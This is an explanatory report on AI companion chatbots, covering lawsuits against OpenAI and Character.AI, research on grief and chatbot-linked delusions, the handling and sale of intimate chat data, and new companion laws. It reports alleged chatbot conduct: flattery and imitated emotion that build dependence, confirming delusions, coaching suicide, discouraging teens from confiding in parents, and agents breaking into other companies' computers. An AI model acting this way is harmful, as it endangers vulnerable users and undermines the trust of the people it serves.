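| Raine (ChatGPT) | Became his closest confidant | Acted as a "suicide coach" |
| Texas graduate student, 23 (ChatGPT) | Goaded him to ignore his family | Failed him in a suicidal crisis |
| Lines (ChatGPT) | Promised a lasting bond and isolated him | Confirmed a religious delusion |
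| Epilepsy death (ChatGPT) | Not the main allegation | Planned a reduction in medication |
| Eight states (ChatGPT) | Flattery and imitated emotion built dependence | Bad medical advice, encouragement of suicide and violence |

Claims that a companion gave bad advice call for a different remedy from claims that its warmth, memory and constant availability caused harm. A company can train a model to refuse to plan medication changes and then test whether it does. To address the second kind of claim, the company would have to change the qualities that many users like best. The claims also overlap, because people may follow bad advice more readily when it comes from something they regard as a friend.

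Plaintiffs often allege that companies deliberately fostered users' attachment. Florida alleges in its complaint that OpenAI built ChatGPT to act as a "friend, ally" and more, according to the Miami Herald. The complaint also quotes OpenAI's admission in April 2025 that GPT-4o's replies had skewed towards excessive support, the trade site PPC Land reports. The admission confirms that the model flattered users, but not that OpenAI intended it to, since training on users' ratings can produce flattery without anyone asking for it. Plaintiffs may not need to prove intent for every claim, because a product can be legally defective even if nobody meant it to be.

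### The eight states

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. All but Arizona's are Republicans. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) points out that the suits share lawyers and long identical passages. They therefore amount to one argument rather than eight separate investigations. Florida had sued in June, and California followed in November, accusing the company of deceptive safety claims, according to KSBY's *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026).

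The eight states mainly allege that OpenAI told the public, and parents in particular, that ChatGPT was safe when it was not. As part of that charge, they allege that ChatGPT coached people to harm themselves or others, gave dangerous medical advice and reinforced delusions. They describe its flattery and imitation of human emotion as ways to increase engagement and build dependence. Arizona also alleges that ChatGPT encouraged teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discouraged them from sharing it with parents or friends. Much of the suits is unrelated to companionship, including claims about AI agents that broke into other companies' computers.

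*‘OpenAI is hurting kids’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the states want financial penalties and court orders to change ChatGPT, and that they also allege a public nuisance. They rely mainly on consumer-protection law, which forbids companies from misleading customers about what they sell. New Mexico used such a law against Meta and won $942 million in penalties and other relief, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). A state can win by proving that OpenAI's safety claims were false, without having to prove that ChatGPT caused any particular death, which is the hardest problem in the private cases. A victory would therefore be little evidence of how often ChatGPT harms people.

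OpenAI answered that it had built age-specific protections that many other AI products lack, that "no system can be perfect", and that rules should apply to the whole industry. It had introduced ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026, with stronger protections around suicide and sexual content. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) notes that all the incidents in the complaints may predate that version. The states doubt that it is safer, and Common Sense Media had reported a week earlier that some of its protections did not work as intended.

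OpenAI also said that nearly nine in ten teenagers on ChatGPT use it for learning, information, skills or productivity, and that they spend under 15 minutes a day on it on average (AsiaOne, *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children*, 2026). Character.AI reported an average of two hours across its users, so the typical teenager's relationship with ChatGPT is probably much less intense. But a 15-minute average could include a small number of teenagers who talk to it for hours. Laura Zimmerman of Common Sense Media also questioned whether OpenAI knows which of its users are teenagers.

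### Grief when a product changes

Companies can also hurt attached users by changing or withdrawing a product. In February 2023 Replika removed erotic role-play, which it had advertised and sold to subscribers. Users wrote that their companions had become cold or been replaced by strangers, and moderators of the main Reddit forum posted links to suicide-prevention services. The next month the company restored the feature for people who had joined before February.

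De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues used Reddit posts, surveys and experiments to study the update in *Lessons from an App Update at Replika AI* (2024). Users who felt their companion was no longer the same individual mourned more and valued the new version less. Replika users also said they felt closer to their companion than to their best human friend, and expected to grieve more for it than for other products they owned. People who answer such surveys are probably more devoted than the average person who downloads the app.

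After the update, many users didn't accept the companion as the same one, as attachment theory predicts, even though it kept its name, appearance and most of its abilities. But users had also lost a feature they had paid for, and some of their anger was what any customer would feel.

When the companion app Soulmate closed in September 2023, all its users lost their companions. For *Deletion, departure, death*, Banks (2024) collected accounts from 58 of them. Some were indifferent, while others grieved as they would for a person. Some tried to recreate their companion on another app, which suggests that they valued a particular character rather than the company's software.

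General-purpose assistants can provoke the same feelings. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o, a model known for its warmth and flattery. After strong protests from users, the company restored it for paying subscribers within days. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day. Given ChatGPT's size, that could still be hundreds of thousands of people.

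Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 social media posts from the campaign to save GPT-4o and found two kinds of loss. Some people had built their work around the model, while others wrote about it as a friend or companion. Taking away users' choice of model turned many private complaints into a collective protest. Posts from a campaign come from its most committed members, so the study can't show how most GPT-4o users felt.

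Grief over losing an AI companion shows that withdrawing the product can itself cause distress, but not that the relationship was bad for the user, since people also grieve for good friends. A company that knows of this risk could give notice, let users keep their conversations and reduce access gradually. Character.AI reduced access gradually for minors, over less than four weeks.

### Delusions

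Since 2025, news reports have described people who came to believe that a chatbot was conscious, divine or revealing a secret discovery. The popular name, "AI psychosis", is not a diagnosis, and most reports describe delusions without other symptoms of psychosis, such as hallucinations. The Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard suggested in 2023 that chatbots might trigger delusions in people prone to them. A chatbot that tends to agree could strengthen a false belief each time the person brings it up, whereas a friend would eventually object.

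In 2025, psychiatrists at the University of California, San Francisco, published one of the first detailed cases. A 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis came to believe she could communicate with her dead brother through a chatbot, which at one point told her she was not crazy. She had also gone without sleep for long periods and was taking a prescribed stimulant, either of which can contribute to psychosis. She recovered with treatment but relapsed months later, again after losing sleep.

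Østergaard and two colleagues searched the clinical notes of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in Denmark and, in a paper published in 2026, reported 38 whose chatbot use had potentially harmful consequences, most often worse delusions. That is about 1 in 1,400. This is probably too low, because clinicians seldom asked about chatbots, but a mention in the notes doesn't prove that the chatbot caused the problem. Some other patients had used chatbots in ways that seemed to help, for instance with loneliness.

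The lawsuits describe more extreme cases. Tech Justice Law's *Amended Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2025) for Allan Brooks says he had no earlier mental illness. Tech Justice Law's similar complaint for Jacob Irwin, who came to believe in a theory of faster-than-light travel, says he spent 63 days in psychiatric hospitals. Another suit concerns a man who killed his mother and then himself after ChatGPT allegedly confirmed his belief that she was spying on him. OpenAI failed to stop that case, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

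### Existing illness, other causes and other users

Many of the people in these cases were ill or in distress before they started using a chatbot. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a plaintiff who already had bipolar disorder, which can cause delusions on its own. He alleges that ChatGPT worsened delusions he already had. Defendants can fairly point to existing illness, and American courts have traditionally been reluctant to hold one party responsible for another's suicide. But existing illness is not a complete defence, because a company that could foresee vulnerable people using its product may have a duty to design for them.

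The number of users matters as well. Worldwide, about 9 people in every 100,000 die by suicide each year. If ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users in October 2025 resembled the world's population and the chatbot had no effect on them, the expected number of deaths among them would be:

800,000,000 × 9 / 100,000 = 72,000 a year

Many of those people would have talked to ChatGPT in their last weeks, and some would have told it how they felt. OpenAI estimated that month that 0.15% of weekly users, about 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. We might therefore see a few dozen lawsuits whether or not ChatGPT was harmless on average. A 1% change in the risk would mean about 720 more or fewer deaths a year, but no one could detect a change that small from individual cases.

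Some users say that a companion kept them alive. Maples and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika, and 30 of them volunteered that it had stopped them from attempting suicide. These accounts call for the same caution as the complaints. People are describing their own lives, often sincerely, but nobody can know what those 30 students would have done without the app. People who believe a companion helped them also have no reason to sue, so the court records contain the worst outcomes and almost none of the best.

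A company is responsible for a particular failure even if its product helps people on average. A carmaker, for example, can be liable to a driver whose brakes failed even if the car saves lives overall. If a chatbot encouraged a suicidal teenager, the company should fix that whether it happened to five people or five thousand. To estimate how many people were affected, researchers would need to compare the chat and health records of people who came to harm with those of similar people who did not. The companies hold the chats and health services hold the medical records, so neither could do this alone.

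## What happens to users' intimate data

Intimate messages typed into a companion app usually go to the company's servers, where the company may keep them for years and use them to train the next version of the chatbot. Advertising companies may learn that the user opened the app, contractors may read some of the chats, and a badly secured database may expose them to strangers. When Character.AI went bankrupt in October 2026, its users learned that a company can also put all its stored conversations up for sale.

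### Why companion chats reveal so much

Many people write to a companion as if nobody else will ever read it, unlike on a social network, where they choose what to show because others will see it. Ben Winters of the Consumer Federation of America wrote to the judge in Character.AI's bankruptcy that such chats can include medical conditions, sexual orientation, money worries and family conflicts. Users also upload voice recordings, photos and videos. In the letter, which Rijo (2026) describes in *What the therapist bot heard*, Winters adds that people share these details unguardedly because they are having a conversation.

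A user might also mention a small town in March, a sister's wedding in May and a rare illness in July. None of these details identifies the user alone, but together they might fit only one person. Removing names before a sale would therefore offer limited protection, according to Sydney Saubestre of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026).

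Much of the information users share is about other people. A woman who complains every night about her husband's drinking gives the company part of his medical history, though he never agreed to its privacy policy and may not know the app exists.

Users also have more to lose by deleting their data from a companion app than from an online shop, which they can replace with another the same day. Deleting a companion's chats may erase what made it seem like a particular person. Character.AI lets users download their data, but they cannot continue the conversation with a file of old messages, and another app's model would play the same character differently. The users most attached to a companion have usually told it the most, and they have the strongest reason not to delete anything.

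### Storage and training

Some messaging services encrypt messages so that only the sender and the recipient can read them. A companion app can't normally do this, because the model must process the text to reply and usually runs on the company's servers. Chats with Character.AI's characters can last for weeks or months, and the company stores every exchange, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats*. If a company kept no data, its companion couldn't remember users from one day to the next.

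The same records are useful for training AI models. Character.AI's August 2025 privacy policy allows the company to train models on chats, voice recordings and sensitive information that it infers about users, according to an automated summary by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms. An inference can reveal more than anything the user typed, for example if software concludes from months of chats that someone is depressed. The policy also lets public characters stay active after the users who created them delete their accounts.

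Terms.Law, a legal information site, interprets Character.AI's policy to mean that the company treats data from 13- to 17-year-olds like adults' data in training, advertising and retention, unless a regional law requires more protection.

Other companies claim similar rights. Luka, which makes Replika, uses conversations to let the companion learn from its user, and Chai has trained on its users' chats. The Consumer Federation of America points out that Meta can use what people write to its AI Studio characters for many purposes.

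### Advertising and trackers

An app can reveal a lot about its users to advertisers without sharing their chats. Many apps contain trackers, which are pieces of code from advertising or analytics companies. When someone opens the app, a tracker may send its maker the phone's advertising identifier, its IP address (which reveals its rough location) and a record of what the person did. The advertising company can match the identifier with records from other apps. Even without seeing any messages, it can learn that the phone's owner uses an erotic chatbot, and at what times.

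The Mozilla Foundation, a non-profit that campaigns for online privacy, reviewed 11 romantic chatbots in February 2024. All but one might share or sell personal data, by Mozilla's reading of their policies, and about half did not give every user the right to delete it. Mozilla counted an average of 2,663 trackers per minute of use. One app, Romantic AI, accounted for most of that average, with 24,354 in a minute. No app contains thousands of different trackers, so most of these must be repeated signals to the same companies.

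In 2025 the privacy software company Surfshark checked the App Store labels of five companion apps. According to the labels, four of the apps might use data to track people across other companies' apps and websites. Developers fill in these labels themselves, so an honest developer's app can look worse than a careless developer's. Surfshark has a reason to publicise such results because it sells protection against tracking.

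Replika has long promised in its privacy policy not to use the content of conversations for advertising. This protects what users say, but it doesn't cover the fact that someone uses Replika or how often. Character.AI went further into advertising as it looked for income. Rijo (2026) reports in *Character.ai users' chats face a $10m sale to Smirks and Pangs* that the company's list of assets for sale included advertising and analytics data, the accounts it used to earn money from other companies' advertisements, and records of which users had opted out.

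Since December 2025, Meta has used what people say to its AI features to choose the advertisements and posts they see, except in the European Union, Britain and South Korea. It excludes topics such as health, religion and sexual orientation, but this depends on software recognising a sensitive topic, which is hard when someone talks about an illness without naming it.

### Staff and contractors

Companies pay people to read some chats, to check for abuse and to grade replies for training. In August 2025, contractors who reviewed conversations with Meta's chatbots told Business Insider they regularly saw users' names, phone numbers and photos alongside intimate messages. Meta said it had strict rules on who could see personal data. The contractors were describing their own work, so their accounts are good evidence that reviewers saw this data, but not of how many users were affected.

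If companies barred everyone from reading users' chats, nobody could review the messages that software flags. Critics of OpenAI object that nobody stepped in when its software allegedly flagged Adam Raine's messages, but someone would have had to read those messages to judge them. A company could limit the intrusion by letting only a few trained people open flagged chats and recording each time they do. Users would still need to know about this before they confide in a chatbot, and some characters assure them that nobody else will see what they write.

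### Leaks

Several smaller services have exposed intimate data since 2024.

| Service | Reported | What was exposed | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muah.AI, a site for AI partners | October 2024 | About 1.9 million email addresses, many linked to users' sexual prompts | A hacker took the database |
| Chattee Chat and GiMe Chat, companion apps | October 2025 | More than 43 million messages and 600,000 images and videos, from over 400,000 users | The company left a server without access controls |
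| Secret Desires, an erotic chatbot and image generator | November 2025 | Nearly 2 million images and videos, some of real women who had not consented | The company left its cloud storage open |
| Bondu, a talking toy for children | January 2026 | More than 50,000 chat transcripts | Anyone with a Google account could enter the company's web portal |

Only the Muah.AI data is known to have reached a thief. Security researchers or journalists found the other three leaks, and the companies then closed them, though someone else may have found them earlier. In three of the four cases, the companies had left the data where anyone who looked could get it. The table can't show how common such leaks are, since a company may never notice one.

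A leak of companion data can be worse than the loss of a password or card number, which can be replaced. Many Muah.AI users had signed up with email addresses that contained their real names. Some of the leaked prompts described the sexual abuse of children, and criminals reportedly used the data to blackmail people.

### How Character.AI's chats came up for sale

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026 and asked to sell substantially all its assets. Disney offered $20 million for a permanent but non-exclusive licence to some of the company's intellectual property. That left the app, the brand, the AI models and the users' data for another buyer.

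Two days after the filing, the attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia told the court that any buyer should honour users' opt-outs. *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats* (Rijo, 2026) reports that they counted 2.1 million US accounts whose holders had said they were under 18. The states set nine conditions for a buyer. The template contract that the company filed on 5 November included none of them, according to *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026).

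The US Trustee, the Justice Department office that oversees bankruptcies, asked on 27 October for a consumer privacy ombudsman, an independent expert who advises the court on what data a company may sell and on what terms. According to Smalley, the office called the company's privacy policy "ambiguous" in its filing and noted that the company had revised it on 1 July, while already trying to sell its assets. The office wanted the company to produce the earlier versions and show how it had told users about the changes.

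Judge Brendan Shannon at first only encouraged the company to consider an ombudsman, according to an MLex report cited in *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). The court later ordered one, and by 18 November the US Trustee had chosen Lucy Thomson, a data-privacy expert, according to *Keeping Kids Safe*, Nguyen's (2026) announcement for Oregon's Department of Justice. She must report on privacy problems and propose protections before any assets are transferred, according to a statement by North Carolina's attorney general summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026).

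Meanwhile, on 14 November, the company had named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, registered in Delaware the day before, as the opening bidder, whose offer sets the price that others must beat. The bidder offered $10 million in cash and agreed to take on some debts. Hong (2026) reports in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* that Character.AI asked the court to keep the bidder's financial backer secret, arguing that disclosure could reveal the backer's investment strategy. The judge accepted the bidder on condition that the company name the backer, which was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, according to Harrison Dupré (2026) in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*. The US Trustee and the ombudsman then withdrew their objections to the choice of opening bidder, according to Giella in *List of States Sounding Alarm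 on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*, but this did not mean they approved of the sale itself.

By then the coalition had grown to 42 attorneys general, from 41 states and the District of Columbia. On 24 November they announced that they objected to the deal. The deal covered the chat histories of more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026). Each chat came with the user's profile, IP address and possibly other location data. The data also included risk scores for users whom Character.AI had flagged. A safety team can use these scores to decide whose chats to check first, but a less careful owner could use them as a list of vulnerable people.

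Smirks and Pangs won the auction on 1 December with a bid worth more than $32 million. The cash part was $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). The full bid comes to about $1.50 per US account, though it also covers the app, the models and the accounts of users in other countries.

As of 5 December 2026, the court had not approved the sale. It had scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December, and the company expected to complete the sale around the end of the month.

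### The company's case and the states' case

Character.AI argues that its privacy policy permits it to transfer personal information if the company is sold. The states cite another line in the policy, "We do not sell personal information for monetary consideration." A lawyer can reconcile the two by distinguishing the sale of a business from the sale of data, but a user who read only the second line would be unlikely to expect their information to be transferred in an auction.

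The date of the July revision matters because American bankruptcy law restricts the sale of personal data according to the company's policy on the day it files for bankruptcy. For Character.AI, that was the July version, although users had written many of the chats under earlier ones. If the policy forbids transferring personal data to outsiders, the company can sell the data only in a way that fits the policy, or after an ombudsman has been appointed and a judge has approved the sale. The states add that their own privacy and consumer-protection laws still apply in bankruptcy, whatever the policy allows.

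In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, the company denies that this is "a sale of user data to a data buyer". It says that Smirks and Pangs will keep the app running and needs the data so that people can still reach their accounts, characters and chats. This is a good argument for transferring the data of active users, some of whom would be distressed to lose their companion, but a weaker one for transferring everyone else's. Character.AI has about 12 million monthly users worldwide, so at least 9 million of the 21 million US accounts must go unused in a typical month. The owners of those accounts gain nothing from continued access and may never hear about the sale.

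Saubestre suggests that customers should at least have to opt in before their data goes to the buyer. An opt-in requirement would fit the company's own argument, because active users could agree the next time they opened the app, and the buyer would not receive the chats of people who had left. It would also make the purchase less valuable to a buyer that wanted old chats for training.

The two sides also disagree about what happens after the sale. Under the contract signed on 16 November, Character.AI's assurances about consent, age checks and minors would expire when the deal closed. *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the contract also required a court order that let the data move "without requiring any further consent" and protected the buyer from claims over past chats. The states concluded that the buyer could ignore deletion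 requests and resell the data. Saubestre believes the old privacy policy would bind a buyer until users agreed to a new one.

The states were objecting to the $10 million offer, as Bradbury (2026) points out in *Private chats could be part of this AI company's bankruptcy sale*, and the winning bid differs in at least one important way. The company now says that the buyer will not receive under-18s' accounts or associated data. It also says the buyer is committed to keeping Character.AI's privacy and safety standards. But promises in a press release are hard to enforce, and users would be better protected if the judge wrote them into the order approving the sale. When the genetic-testing company 23andMe went bankrupt in 2025, the buyer agreed to follow its existing privacy policy and let customers delete their data.

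Excluding minors' accounts may also leave some minors' chats in the sale. A girl who confided in a character at 15, in 2023, is now 18, and the company's announcement does not make clear whether her old chats count as a minor's data. The states want all chats that people wrote as minors left out. Chats from teenagers who gave a false date of birth could also be sold, unless Character.AI's age checks have since identified them. It is also unclear what will happen to the excluded chats. Deleting them would protect the children who wrote them but could destroy evidence that families need for lawsuits.

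### Models that have already learned from the chats

The buyer would also get Character.AI's models, and excluding a chat from the sale does not remove it from a model trained on it. Training adjusts a model's parameters so that it is more likely to produce text like its training data. Usually no single conversation can be found in those parameters, but models sometimes memorise passages. In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues got GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to reproduce names, phone numbers and email addresses from its training data.

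A model can also keep the commercial value of a chat without memorising any of it. If a company trains a reward model on children's conversations, the model learns which replies keep children talking. A new owner could use that knowledge even if all the conversations had been deleted.

In *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*, an opinion article for Tech Policy Press, Bryan Jones (2026) argues for delaying the sale so the court can first find out how the company built its models. According to Jones, Character.AI discloses that it trains on users' interactions, and Kentucky's attorney general alleges that it used children's emotional disclosures to improve its model without proper parental consent. The states have asked the court to exclude from the sale models trained on certain sensitive data.

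The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency, has made companies destroy models before. In 2022 it required the owner of Kurbo, a weight-loss app for children, to delete any models built on data it had improperly collected from children under 13. It had earlier made Everalbum, a photo app, delete facial-recognition models. But both companies had agreed to settle FTC charges, whereas nobody has yet proved that Character.AI's training was illegal. A bankruptcy judge must also consider the creditors, who would get less money if the company had to destroy its models, and the users, who might lose their characters.

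Retraining may be an alternative to selling the models as they are or destroying them. Character.AI told its proposed buyer that it had kept records of where each model's transferred training data came from and which consents applied. If the records are complete, the owner could retrain from the open-weight model that Character.AI started with, leaving out the children's chats. That would take time and money, but much less than training a model from scratch. The characters could keep their names and histories, though they might talk a little differently, which some users would notice.

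### Italy's fine on Replika's maker

In February 2023 Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, ordered Luka, the company behind the companion app Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data, mainly because of the risks to children and emotionally vulnerable people. It fined the company €5 million in April 2025.

The Garante, Italy's data protection authority, found that Luka, the company behind Replika, had not identified a legal basis for processing users' data. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to have a legal basis, such as the user's consent or a contract, for each purpose for which they use personal data. The Garante also found the privacy policy inadequate and noted that Replika had no way of checking ages, although Luka claimed to exclude minors. Luka later added age checks, but the Garante still found them deficient. Luka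 could challenge the decision in an Italian court.

The fine concerned how Replika operated in early 2023, so it doesn't establish that the app is unlawful today. However, SAICC's legal analysis *Companionship without privacy* concludes that most AI companions are unlawful in their current state. In *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026), the European consumer organisation BEUC doubts that consent is a sound basis for using such sensitive data when the user is vulnerable. A lonely person who must click "agree" before they can talk to their companion again is not in a good position to refuse.

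When it announced the fine, the Garante opened a separate investigation into how Luka trains the model behind Replika. It asked the company what data it uses, how it assesses the risks at each stage of development, and whether it makes the data anonymous or replaces names with codes.

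## What laws and regulators cover, and what they miss

Laws specific to AI companions are new. New York and California have each passed two since 2025, and China issued national rules in 2026. The European Union regulates companions through its AI Act, which covers AI products in general. The laws differ most in which chatbots they count as companions, whether they protect adults, and whether companies must test their products before release.

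| Law | In force from | Main duties | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 2 February 2025 (manipulation), 2 August 2026 (disclosure) | No harmful manipulation; tell people they are talking to an AI | National authorities |
| New York, Article 47 | 5 November 2025 | Crisis referrals; regular notices that the chatbot is not human | Attorney general |
| California, SB 243 | 1 January 2026 | Crisis referrals; notices; limits for users known to be minors | Injured users, through lawsuits |
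| China, interim measures | 15 July 2026 | Safety assessment before launch; no inducing of dependence; no virtual partners for minors | Internet regulator and other agencies |
| New York, Article 48 | 1 January 2027 | None of 12 "unsafe" features for minors; age checks | Attorney general |
| California, Adam's Law | 1 January 2027, mostly 1 July 2027 | Age checks; risk assessments; time limits and other protections for minors | Public prosecutors and harmed families |

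### Notices and crisis referrals

New York's first companion law, Article 47 of its General Business Law, took effect on 5 November 2025, according to the law firm Nelson Mullins' guide *New York Laws “RAISE” the Bar in Addressing AI Safety*. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025), requires a company to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and refer the user to a crisis service. The company must also tell users of any age that they are not talking to a human, at the start of a conversation (once a day is enough) and every three hours if the conversation continues. The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 for each day of violation.

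California's SB 243, published as the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), has similar rules on crises. Companies must tell users that the chatbot is artificial only if a reasonable person might otherwise think it is human. When a company knows that a user is a minor, it must disclose that the chatbot is an AI, suggest a break every three hours, and take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexual images or telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

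From July 2027, companies must also report to California's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many times they referred a user to a crisis service. A rise in that number could mean that more users are in distress or that the company has become better at noticing it. The reports will not include what happened to users after the referral.

### Adam's Law

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's second AI companion law, SB 1119, on 10 September 2026. Legislators named it after Adam Raine, whose parents are suing OpenAI over his death. The bill passed the state Senate 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4 (Office of Senator Steve Padilla, *A Victory for Children*). OpenAI supported it (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*).

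From January 2027, the enacted text (CalMatters, 2026) requires companies either to determine each user's age or to give everyone the protections meant for children. From July 2027, a company that admits children must assess the risks to them before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot, and must take measures that reasonably reduce those risks.

Unless a parent changes the settings, a child will be able to chat for one hour at a time and two hours a day. The chatbot will not send push notifications or draw on earlier conversations, though the rules on memory are looser for 16- and 17-year-olds. The company must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from:

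- expressing romantic interest in a child
- claiming to be conscious or to have emotions
- encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support
- flattering the child excessively
- discouraging breaks, or discouraging the child from telling an adult about a health or safety concern
- presenting a purchase as necessary to keep the relationship going

Testers have found many of these behaviours in live apps. The list comes closer to regulating emotional dependence than anything in SB 243, which mostly covers suicide, sexual content and disclosure.

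When a child may be about to self-harm, the law lets companies choose between notifying a parent whose account is linked to the child's, unless that would put the child in serious danger, and giving the child a direct way to reach a crisis line. Lecher and Padilla's office both describe the alert to parents as a requirement, but it is one of two options. A company must tell a parent, where practicable, once it knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with the chatbot.

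Adam's Law also appears to leave a six-month gap in protections for minors. It deletes SB 243's special protections for them on 1 January 2027, but most of the replacements do not begin until 1 July. Until then, California companies would have no specific duty to remind a child to take a break.

Prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. Families can sue when a violation causes actual harm, but emotional harm counts only if it amounts to serious emotional distress.

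### New York's list of unsafe features

New York went further on 28 October 2026, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed Senate Bill 9051B (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*), which became Article 48. It forbids companies to give minors a chatbot with any of the 12 features listed in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). These include suggesting that the chatbot is human or feels human emotions, implying a personal relationship with the user, flattering the user, making emotional appeals, and encouraging secrecy or isolation. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation and ask a court to order the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and of algorithms trained on it.

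A parent might want some of the 12 features. A chatbot may not suggest that it is a "real or fictional individual or character" that is human, so a history pupil could not interview a simulated Abraham Lincoln. Another clause bars the chatbot from using anything personal that the child said more than 12 hours earlier or in a previous session. This would make a companion less like a friend, but as written it would also stop the chatbot from considering that the child mentioned suicide last week. California avoided this problem by excluding information needed for a child's safety from its definition of memory. New York's attorney general can write detailed regulations, which could clarify the clause.

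### China's measures

China's Interim Measures for the Management of AI Human-Like Interaction Services are the most detailed national rules on AI companions. The Cyberspace Administration of China and four other agencies issued the final text on 10 April 2026, and it took effect on 15 July. *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), by the law firm Latham & Watkins, goes through the measures article by article.

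Unlike the American laws, the measures protect adults as well as children against dependence. A company may not induce emotional dependence in any user, damage a user's real relationships or emotionally manipulate users into unreasonable decisions. If someone shows signs of excessive dependence, it must remind them that they are talking to an AI and, after every two hours of continuous use, show them how long they have been chatting. If a user asks to leave, the service must end the interaction promptly without obstructing them. Many of the replies to goodbyes that De Freitas and colleagues collected would break that rule.

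Minors may not have a virtual partner or family member, and children under 14 need a guardian's consent for other human-like services. Companies may not train models on sensitive personal information from conversations without the user's separate consent. They must also assess safety and report to a provincial regulator before launch, and again when they reach 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. App stores must check that the company has done this before listing a companion app.

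The highest fine, for a violation that endangers life or health and causes harm, is only 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), roughly what Character.AI took in every four hours in August 2026. But regulators can also order a company to stop offering the service. In response to the rules, ByteDance and Alibaba announced that they would close the user-made characters in their assistants, Doubao and Qwen, on the day the rules took effect, and Tencent removed a similar feature from Yuanbao on 30 June, as Song and Wen (2026) report in *New rules on human-like AI take effect*, an article in Chinese for *National Business Daily*. Xue Jun, a law professor at Peking University, told them that the companies feared the cost of compliance and could not be sure what counted as "emotional interaction". The closures also took characters away from users who had grown attached to them, though the rules were intended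 to protect those users.

### Europe and Australia

The EU's AI Act contains two rules that matter for companions. Article 5 bans AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, or exploit weaknesses due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. The ban covers effects as well as intentions, so a company could break it without meaning to. But it applies only if the system materially distorts someone's behaviour in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. A companion that delays a user's goodbye by a minute and a half on one evening would hardly meet that standard. The Act's preamble recognises that harm can accumulate, but a regulator would need to show that it had, and the best trials have found no measurable damage to health after a month of light use.

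Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires companies to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. Companies can meet this requirement by telling users once, at the first interaction. The Act doesn't list companion chatbots among the high-risk systems that need checks before sale. A chatbot that infers a user's emotions from their voice may fall under the high-risk category for emotion recognition, but one that infers them from typed messages does not, because that category covers only systems that use biometric data.

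Britain's Online Safety Act was written with social networks in mind. In November 2024 the regulator, Ofcom, said the Act covers chatbots that one user makes and others can talk to, such as those on Character.AI. A chatbot that only talks privately with its user may not be covered unless it searches the web or can produce pornography. In February 2026 the British government said it would extend the Act's duties on illegal content to all chatbots. Those duties would still not cover emotional dependence, because making a user attached to a chatbot is not illegal.

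Australia's rules aimed at companions also focus on content. Industry codes in force since March 2026 require services whose chatbots can produce sexual or self-harm material to check users' ages before giving access to it. The eSafety Commissioner, Australia's online-safety regulator, can seek penalties of up to A$49.5 million. In October 2025, the commissioner ordered four companion companies, including Character.AI and Chai, to explain how they protect children.

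### The federal government in the United States

On 11 September 2025 the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to answer questions about chatbots that act as companions. It asked how the companies make money from engagement, how they develop and approve characters, what they do with personal information, and how they test for harm before and after release. The answers could fill many of the gaps in public knowledge about how companies train these chatbots.

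The inquiry was a study under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets the agency demand information without accusing anyone of breaking the law. Such studies usually end in a report, which can take years. The FTC sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and published its findings in September 2024. Congress has also investigated chatbots, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025) credits this scrutiny with shaping the state laws.

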